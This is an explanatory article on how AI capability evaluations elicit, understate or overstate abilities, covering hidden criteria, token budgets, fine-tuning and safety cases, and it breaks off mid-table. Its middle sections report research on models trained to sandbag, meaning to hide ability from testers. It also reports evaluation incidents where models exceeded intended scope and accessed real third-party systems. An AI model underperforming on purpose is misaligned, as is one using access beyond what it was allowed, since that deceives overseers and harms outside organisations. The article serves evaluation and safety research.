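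A hidden criterion makes a test more useful only if the agent will meet similar gaps in its instructions in real use, as the calculation about the two companies showed. A requirement that every customer writes into the prompt is therefore a poor one to hide, even if the agent could easily infer it.

Finally, one habit shouldn't be enough to pass every task. An agent that always edits the changelog will seem perceptive if every project needs a changelog entry. Speer and colleagues addressed this problem by using exercises with different demands, and a benchmark could do the same by including some projects whose contributors' page allows only the release manager to edit the changelog. The agent that edits out of habit would fail those projects, while one that reads the page would get both kinds right.

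## How much capability does better elicitation uncover?

Besides telling an agent how it will be scored, a tester can show it examples, give it better tools, let it work longer or train it on similar tasks. Any of these may reveal an ability the first test missed, but some can also give the agent an ability it lacked.

### From clearer instructions to fine-tuning

The table arranges the main methods as a rough ladder, with the bug fix from the first section as the example. Several appear in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Fine-tuning, at the top of the ladder, means training an existing model further on a relatively small set of examples.

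| Method | Example from the bug fix | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Say that every fix needs a changelog line | Tells the agent the goal |
| Worked examples | Show two earlier fixes with their changelog entries | Tells it the goal, and may add skill by showing a method |
| Tools | Let the agent run the export function | Removes an obstacle |
| Scaffold | Have the agent review its work before submitting | Removes an obstacle, and may hint at the goal |
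| More computation | Raise the limit from 50 steps to 500 | Removes an obstacle |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on the project's past fixes | Can do all three |

The most important distinction is between telling an agent what counts as success and telling it how to succeed. Telling it "Every fix needs a line in the changelog" specifies what counts as success, which raises q in the earlier model. Telling it "The loop stops one row too early" shows it how to succeed, because an agent that could never have found the fault can now repair it, and this raises a.

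Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, draw a similar line for prompts. They say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

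A tester can also ask whether a sentence would be useful in the prompt for every task. "Read the project's guidelines" would be, but a remark about the loop would help with only one bug. This check is imperfect because a sentence about one project's odd rule would fail it, even if the rule gives away nothing about the repair.

### Changing only what the prompt states

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the lowest step of the ladder almost in isolation. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each. Every prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20, rotated so that each requirement appeared equally often. They could then use the same grader to compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

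Leaving a requirement unstated lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% across three models, but in 41.1% of cases, a model still met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained models to follow common formatting conventions. If so, much of what looks like good inference of unstated criteria is habit, which can change between versions of a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, the new version was 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A tester who scored skimmability without telling the model could have mistaken this change for a loss of skill.

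Disclosing a long list of requirements at once can also make a score understate a model's ability to carry them out. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. If the requirements were independent, a model would satisfy all 19 about 78% of the time at the 98.7% rate and about 5% of the time at GPT-4o's lower rate. Some requirements conflicted, but the researchers also found steep drops where they could see no conflict.

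A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state tended to drop those the model followed by default. This raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

These were short writing tasks and the models are now old, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold for current agents. The newer agents in the earlier table gained more from TiGanEval's full specifications, but TiGanEval's partial instructions also left out more.

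### Scaffolds and computing budgets

Changing the scaffold can matter as much as disclosing criteria. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares the same models' scores with different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o scored 23% with one public scaffold and 33.2% with another. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's runs, while DeepSeek reported 57.6%.

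Different teams ran some of these tests, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that changed. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools they were given, so part of the gain comes from removing that obstacle. But some scaffolds also produce several solutions and choose the best, which amounts to using more computation.

AISI has measured the effect of computation more cleanly by running the same models with increasing token budgets. A token budget limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can read and write during a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the budget reached at least ten million tokens.

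The effect is larger in time horizons, which AISI bases on an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best current models on cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimates a time horizon of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

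Testers may not be able to find a ceiling by raising the budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the budget by a given factor, and they saw no plateau, so even their highest recorded score is only a lower bound on the agents' capability.

More computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

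An agent usually gets no feedback on an unstated criterion. If its repair crashes, it can see the error and try again, but forgetting the changelog produces no error. It could spend 450 more steps testing the export function and still lose the 30 points. This may be part of why longer reasoning added so little in the simulated-phone benchmark. The 2026 paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* notes that scores that level off as computation increases may mean that more computation really doesn't help, or that the test's own rules impose the limit. A hidden criterion is one such rule, and a tester could mistake the plateau it causes for the limit of the agent's ability.

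### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

In an ordinary evaluation, testers don't know the agent's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it they missed. Researchers have got around this by deliberately hiding an ability and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is a rough measure of how much ability there is to recover.

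Fine-tuning recovered most of the capability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's answers, worked well for code but much less well for mathematics, where the model's default attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

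Hofstätter and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with *The Elicitation Game*, which compared several ways to elicit hidden abilities from models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter's team found prompting could recover some hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Attempts to steer the models by adding to their internal signals failed.

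Le and colleagues got better results by setting those internal signals to the values they take when a model is doing its best. On 11 models with passwords, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the hidden and full scores, about the same as fine-tuning. On three of the models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models with another kind of safeguard, which disrupts the signals again at every step. The method needs a few examples of the model doing its best, and in the main tests the researchers used the password to get them. An outside tester wouldn't have the password, so the recovery rates are probably optimistic for a real audit.

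*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the exercise more realistic by not telling the testers which models were sandbagging (concealing ability in an evaluation). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. Prompting mostly misled the testers. Many prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, raised the scores of ordinary models at least as much as those of the underperforming models, and one of the underperforming models gained less from prompting than some ordinary models did.

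Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the researchers established this for one of them only after the game. That model underperformed on only one test, and training it on demonstrations from other tests made no difference there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted method.

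One example can't teach a model to program, so it must mainly have shown the model which of its existing abilities was wanted. A sentence about the changelog does much the same for an agent that can already write documentation. Fine-tuning is therefore a powerful way to find ability that the first test missed, but it doesn't show well why the test missed it, because a demonstration that includes a changelog entry both discloses the criterion and shows how to meet it.

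The high recovery rates also come from abilities that researchers hid artificially. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the hidden ability may be easier to recover than one a model has never had reason to use, because they had specially trained it. In a small-scale check, models that had hidden the ability since the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learned to hide it afterwards.

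### Does training uncover ability or create it?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to tell eliciting a capability from creating one. Training elicits a capability if it makes a model more likely to do things that were already within practical reach, and creates one if it brings new things within practical reach. The definition specifies practical reach because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so nearly everything is possible in principle from the start.

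They illustrate this with a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, A and B, the ideal result of this training is

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((reward for A − reward for B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward for A is one point higher and β is 0.2, so the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the agent updated the changelog in 1% of runs before training, it will now do so in about 60%. If it did so in one run in a million, it will still do so in only about one in 7,000. The same training can therefore transform a rare habit and leave a much rarer one practically invisible.

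Before crediting or blaming the training, a tester can sample the original model many times to see whether the right answer ever turns up. If it appears in three runs out of a thousand, the ability was there but unreliable.

This check isn't always conclusive. According to *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), many researchers now think that standard reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. The paper describes a variant in which a model trains on prompts that include a weaker model's wrong drafts. This training improved the model's chance of getting at least one correct answer on competition mathematics problems, even when it had many attempts. The paper calls this an expansion of capability, but also describes it as surfacing dormant abilities. Both descriptions can fit, depending on how many attempts one allows before concluding that the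 model can't produce an answer.

### Can elicitation overshoot?

A tester who tries hard enough to elicit an ability may end up teaching it to the model. Taylor and colleagues saw an extreme case with noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model trained on one winning game could win every time by repeating its moves. Most models reached nearly 100%, but that is almost no evidence of how well they could play the game.

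Subtler cases are harder to judge. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 percentage points from a single demonstration, although the password raised its score by only 13. Two ordinary models also gained about 10 points each on other tests. A tester therefore couldn't treat the 35 points as the amount of capability that had been hidden. The additional gains may still be real, because ordinary models can also fall short of their best, and the password may not bring out everything a model can do.

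Repeated attempts can also overestimate capability. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries, but someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. An agent trying to open a locked file knows at once whether it has succeeded, but a user with 20 research plans may not know which is sound. If hidden tests select the best attempt, the tester has supplied judgement that the user may lack.

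The usual reply is that tests for dangerous capabilities should approximate a determined user, who would also explain exactly what they wanted, try many prompts and pay for more computation. A tester who held back to avoid overestimating capability would then underestimate what that user could achieve.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the user. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their access to computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need both to write good prompts and to judge the output. Fine-tuning on an expert's solutions is a fair test if the user could obtain such solutions and train the model, but it overstates what someone who can only type questions into a website could get from the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability leaves out anything that only fine-tuning would reveal,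 but they note that people with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could still exploit it.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of hints about the solution. A user who doesn't know the missing step can't put it in the prompt, and one who does know it needs less help than the agent's score suggests. Disclosing the criteria avoids this problem because almost any user can say what they want. It overstates capability only if the wording also gives away the method, as some of the TiGanEval specifications may do.

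### Protocols for testers

Government institutes have started to write guidance on elicitation. The fullest is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It concentrates on automated tests of models, though many of its recommendations also apply to agents. The network warns that testers may miss abilities that a model doesn't show under default settings, or may tune the set-up so closely to the test that the score is too high.

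To guard against the second error, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The tester explores freely on a handful, typically two to five, and uses most of the rest, perhaps 70–80% of the total, to refine the prompts and settings. The tester doesn't look at the remaining 20–30% until the set-up is final, and reports only the score on those. The refinements the network lists include rewording instructions to make them less ambiguous, with a record of every change and its effect.

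Tuning the prompt on some tasks and testing it on others can reveal that the prompt contains hints about particular tasks, but not that it exploits a quirk of the whole benchmark. If the grader requires double quotation marks everywhere, the tester will learn this from the tuning tasks and add it to the prompt. The score on the unseen tasks will then rise too, although the agent may not have improved at anything outside that benchmark.

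The network also separates how a model produces its answers from how the tester scores them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. For a comparison with disclosed criteria, this would mean giving every agent the same criteria, but not necessarily in the same words.

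AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. The steps are to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report both what worked and what didn't. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute.

Much of the work of eliciting an agent's capability is deciding which failures to fix before recording a score. A crash, a needless refusal or a cut-off instruction is weak evidence about ability, and a small general change will usually fix it. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea can't be fixed this way, so it should count against the agent once the tester has made an honest attempt to help. Other failures come from habits that are useful on some tasks and harmful on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes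 fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens before it finishes.

If an agent reads an ambiguous instruction sensibly and loses points for it, the task is at fault, and the tester should fix it and rerun it. A forgotten changelog is less clear-cut. If the contributors' page contains the rule, adding a general sentence about following written guidelines to every prompt might fix the problem, but no general sentence would lead an agent to create a file called NOTES-7.txt.

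## Do under-specified evaluations misstate capabilities that matter for safety?

Whether a tester should supply a missing instruction depends partly on whether the user would intend the harm. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network will tell it what they want, so a test that hides its criteria can seriously understate that danger. The same kind of test may be the right way to measure accidental harm, such as when an agent clearing disk space deletes a company's only backups because nobody mentioned them.

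### Who states the goal?

For misuse, the relevant score is the one a model gets when it is told how it will be scored, as long as it is told only what the attacker knows. An attacker who gets a useless answer can explain what was wrong and try again, so a model that failed only because it misread the request offers little protection.

Accidents happen because users leave things out of their instructions, so an agent's score when it isn't told the criteria is relevant to accident risk. Here a low score indicates more danger, because an agent that misses unstated precautions is more dangerous than one that takes them. The score partly measures propensity, since an agent may think of the backups and delete the files anyway. Whether it forgot or knowingly took the risk hardly matters for predicting how often people lose files, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. A reminder in the scaffold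 would probably help more with a forgetful agent than with one that habitually takes the risk.

An agent might also pursue a harmful goal of its own. It would not have to guess what anyone else wanted, so marks it lost in a test by misreading the tester's wishes are almost no evidence about how well it could carry out its own plan. Carrying out that plan would still require noticing things nobody had told it, such as whether someone was monitoring its work.

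| Source of harm | Who sets the goal | Relevant score | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misusing the model | The user, as precisely as they can | Disclosed | Less danger |
| A careless agent | The user, incompletely | Undisclosed | More danger |
| An agent with a harmful goal of its own | The agent | Disclosed | Less danger |

### Capture-the-flag tests

Cyberattack tests often have a stated goal. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must retrieve protected data, called the flag, from a computer system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Getting in may be very hard, but the agent knows what it is looking for, and the grader can check whether it has the right flag.

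In the earlier model, a hidden criterion lowers the pass rate by (1 − q)(a − b), which is at most 1 − q. If an agent tries to capture the flag in 99% of runs, misunderstanding the goal lowers its pass rate by at most one percentage point. The score can still be too low if the token budget was too small, or too high if the agent finds the answer online when the tester wanted it to break in.

Telling an agent its goal does not tell it how far it may go to reach that goal. In nine of AISI's 43 runs (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the evaluation's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A grader that checks only for the flag would miss this behaviour,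 so a tester who keeps only the scores can have good evidence of what an attacker could do with the model but no evidence of the damage it might do unasked.

False information in the instructions can matter too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed this would have had some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise, so the incidents alone don't show that it would attack a server it knew to be real. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

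### Biology tests

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

How much a test should disclose about its scoring depends on whether it represents experts or beginners. In a harmless invented example, a tester asks for a plan to grow a yeast culture and gives a third of the marks for explaining how to check for contamination. An experienced biologist would know to ask about contamination, but a beginner wouldn't, and the beginner's culture might well fail if the model left it out. Adding "include contamination checks" to the prompt would therefore overstate how much the model helps beginners.

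Even in a test of misuse, the prompt should leave out technical requirements that a beginner wouldn't know about. Knowing what to check is also part of what makes an expert valuable, so a model that has to be told can't fully replace one. But a beginner can specify the purpose, the amount of detail and the equipment available. If the rubric rewards a ten-page protocol and the prompt asks only for "a plan", a short answer loses marks for a lack of detail that any user could fix with a second message.

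The format of the test also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, which graders often score with rubrics written with help from domain experts. A multiple-choice question makes it fairly clear what kind of answer will earn the mark, whereas an expert writing a rubric may include points that seem too obvious to mention in the question.

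### AI research and long autonomous work

Tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026 provide the clearest sign of a specification problem in a safety evaluation. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research and development. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

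Choosing the wrong measure of success is almost entirely a failure to infer how the work will be judged. METR did not report how much this error lowered Mythos 5's results, or what happened when someone named the right measure. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

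Choosing poor measures is a shortcoming in a model meant to fully automate research, because nobody would be there to correct it. It is much less of an obstacle to speeding up human researchers, who can name the measure in a sentence. The same result could therefore be fair evidence against a model's ability to automate research but misleading evidence against its ability to speed up researchers.

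METR's later tests of Anthropic's models included a task with a much clearer goal. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 on both this task and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Mythos 5.2's strong performance on the speedrun was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 (the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use) on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

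MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, gives agents long tasks with a clear goal. Agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. According to a METR progress report (2026), current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

| Test | What the agent has to produce | Room for hidden criteria |
|---|---|---|
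| Capture the flag | A specific piece of data | Very little |
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | A faster training run | Little |
| MirrorCode | A working copy of an existing program | Little, because the original settles most questions |
| Sunlight | Open-ended research and a report | A lot |

Open-ended tasks seem to suffer most from hidden criteria, and capture-the-flag tests may suffer least. Length does little harm by itself if the agent has a reference to aim for, such as the original program in MirrorCode. But a longer task gives the tester more chances to leave out a requirement, and under all-or-nothing scoring these omissions compound, because missing any one requirement fails the whole task.

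METR's findings are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Verifiable tasks also differ from open-ended research in that agents can check their own progress and developers can train models with automatic graders. Either difference might make a model do worse at open-ended research, even if it knew exactly what readers of its report wanted.

Using only tasks with explicit goals would avoid the problem, but it would leave out much of what researchers do. The International Network warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. This matters more as models improve. Based on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

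### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. It also said that it uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. An error is most worrying when a safety case depends on a model being unable to do something.

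Suppose a developer considers a model safe if it completes a dangerous three-part task less than half the time. Agent A, the invented agent from the earlier model, scores 33.6% when the three criteria are undisclosed, so the developer would consider it safe. But a user who stated all three criteria would succeed 85.7% of the time. Overestimating a weak model could lead the developer to add needless safeguards or delay a release. Further tests could correct that mistake, but nobody could take back a dangerous model's weights once they were public.

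A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because one genuine success shows that a model can do something at least sometimes, while a failure may only mean that the model misunderstood the goal.

Anthropic (2025) made an argument of this sort in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, saying that the model's capabilities and propensities gave strong reassurance against harms that would require it to work very reliably for long periods while evading detection. Such work has many requirements, so tests of it are among the most exposed to hidden criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

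Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of that argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Still, if limited capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, underestimating that capability undermines most of the case for its safety.

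Capability tests can also stop supporting such arguments because models do too well on them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered an earlier report, from February 2026, which argued that this risk was very low. The tests had saturated (models scored too near the top for the results to reveal a limit), so Anthropic's claim about capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of similar colleagues could have disagreed (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

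The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR then examined the question with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also thought that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. This is a case of a developer's assessment being too low, but METR did not attribute the underestimate to unstated criteria.

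Some arguments compare a new model with an older one. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Such a comparison still holds if a hidden criterion lowers both models' scores equally, but it can fail if the newer model is worse at guessing what the tester wants. In TiGanEval, two models that scored about equally well with the full specification were 13.5 points apart without it.

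Adding more benchmarks does not necessarily help. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. Averaging so many scores removes much of the random error, but if many of the benchmarks leave the same kind of requirement unstated, the average will still be biased.

METR has also checked for strategic underperformance, another cause of misleadingly low scores. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. But a model that honestly misreads a task could pass such a review and still score below its ability.

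When a developer relies on a model being strong enough, the asymmetry reverses, and telling the model too much in the test becomes more dangerous than telling it too little. Suppose a monitor, a model that watches other agents for sabotage, catches 90% of attempts when its prompt describes the kind of sabotage to expect, but only 60% when it doesn't (both figures are invented). Nobody will describe a new kind of sabotage to the monitor in advance, so the developer should use the lower figure.

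### What the rules require on elicitation

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes rules on testing. The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

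According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. Their elicitation must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The institute suggests measures such as more computation, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

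To match potential misusers, an evaluation needs to state the goal in full, but to match expected use, it often needs a short, incomplete request. A developer that ran only one version could satisfy only half of the requirement. The institute's examples do not specifically mention telling the model what the grader will score, although prompt engineering could include this. The International Network adds that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal and external validity, which a developer could hardly do without knowing whether the instructions caused the failures.

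OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework connect test results to decisions. How well the companies elicit capabilities depends on how they run the tests. In its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, which helps prevent refusals from hiding ability. The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers reported their elicitation methods, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores on some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

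Repeated attempts can compensate for hidden criteria, but only if the agent's guesses vary. If agent A's five attempts at the three-criterion task were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time without the agent being told the criteria, slightly more often than a single attempt succeeds when it is told. But if the agent always leaves out the same thing, for instance because it never writes documentation unless asked, five attempts are no better than one. Adding a sentence that states the criterion would work in both cases and take less compute than repeated attempts.

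### Is "systematically understate" supported?

Under-specified evaluations can understate what a model can do, but the evidence doesn't establish that they systematically understate dangerous capabilities. For that to be true, the errors in the tests that safety decisions depend on would have to be mostly underestimates.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from SWE-bench, which OpenAI used to assess whether its models were autonomous enough to pose a risk. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled after OpenAI removed doubtful tasks, including ones with unstated requirements, so the original score probably understated a capability that mattered for safety. METR's observations of Mythos 5 also come from a safety evaluation, but they don't include an estimate of how many points the model lost. None of the evaluators discussed here reports giving a model the same dangerous-capability test with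 and without telling it the scoring criteria.

The rest of the case extrapolates from coding benchmarks, and there are good reasons to doubt that their error rates carry over. Many of the SWE-bench faults arose because its tests were written to check one developer's fix, and Ding found almost no arbitrary hidden details in benchmarks whose designers wrote the tasks to match the tests. Scoring by a flag or a training time leaves less room for such details than testing for a function name that a developer chose privately. Coding benchmarks can also overstate capability. METR's study of maintainers found that the tests passed many patches the maintainers wouldn't merge.

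OpenAI's warning that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases is better supported because OpenAI doesn't claim that the errors run in one direction. When misuse tests state the goal, as capture-the-flag challenges do, evaluators have little reason to raise the scores to allow for hidden criteria, though small token budgets may still make them too low. When open-ended research is scored on criteria the model never saw, the scores may substantially understate its capabilities, but nobody has measured by how much. A developer who cites a low score on such a test as evidence of safety should first test how the model performs when it is told the criteria.

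## How can a test tell not knowing the goal from not being able to reach it?

A tester can tell whether an agent didn't know the goal or couldn't reach it by running the same tasks several times and changing only what the agent is told. The four-condition experiment below is original to this reference, though researchers have already used most of its parts separately. Every run starts from an identical copy of the environment, with the same scaffold, token limit and grader. The pass rates are invented.

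| Condition | What the agent receives | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The usual instructions | 39% |
| Padded | The usual instructions, plus irrelevant text as long as the full criteria | 39% |
| Notice | The usual instructions, plus a sentence saying that other requirements apply and the agent should find them, padded to the same length | 50% |
| Disclosed | The usual instructions, plus everything the grader checks | 67% |

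The padded and original versions score the same, so extra text alone has no effect here. The notice adds 11 points, from requirements that the agent could find but hadn't looked for. Not looking is closer to a propensity than to a limit on ability. Disclosure adds another 17 points, from criteria that the agent missed even when looking, either because it searched badly or because nobody could have found them. The agent still fails 33% of tasks when given the criteria. Most of those failures are probably failures of execution, but the test can't distinguish them from failures caused by a faulty grader or an overlooked line in the instructions.

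The original and disclosed scores give a range, 39% to 67%, instead of a single score. This resembles the bounds that economists get by pushing participants in opposite directions, except that each end is also informative on its own. The lower end estimates how well the agent does on a short request, and the upper end estimates how well it does when someone spells out what they want, though that isn't a ceiling on what it can do.

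### Choosing the text for each condition

The closest published precedent is *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can write secure web applications. It grades solutions to 392 programming tasks with both functional tests and real attacks. Its three prompts give no security reminder, a generic one, or a list of the weaknesses the attacks target. Farinha (2026) reports in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* that the list raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct and secure programs from 56.1% to 68.6%.

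BaxBench has no padded condition, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives a reason to add one. It found that models did substantially worse as their input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. The kind of padding also matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice exam without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A tester should therefore pad with ordinary prose, such as a history of the project.

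Irrelevant requirements would be a worse choice for measuring the effect of length, because the agent might try to meet them, but they are useful for checking whether any advice at all would have helped. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that one model wrote safe C++ code 94.4% of the time with guidance chosen for the task and 14.1% of the time with guidance about random weaknesses.

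Maloo (2026) makes an argument in *KWBench* that is a good objection to the notice. The paper tested whether models recognise what kind of problem a professional situation presents, for example that a tight deadline on a takeover offer suggests the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. Maloo argues that even a general hint to consider adversarial dynamics changes the task from recognising the problem to following an instruction. The score with the notice therefore can't replace the original score, and a tester who can run only two conditions should drop the notice and the padding.

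A test has to disclose every criterion, because disclosing only some can lower the score on the rest. Farinha wrote a manual and gave Claude security requirements from it. On 59 Python tasks, the share passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the number passing every functional test fell from 25 to 20. In a similar experiment on BaxBench, one of the stricter programs required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used "pass1". Nobody had told the model that it had to accept short passwords.

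More information may not help every model. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same programming projects with increasingly complete specifications, and only four did best with the complete version. When disclosure lowers a score, the tester should check whether the agent lost track of the longer instructions before concluding anything about its ability.

### An example with 200 tasks

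Suppose that a tester runs 200 tasks once in the original condition and once in the disclosed condition, with these invented results.

| | Passes when disclosed | Fails when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes when undisclosed** | 70 | 8 |
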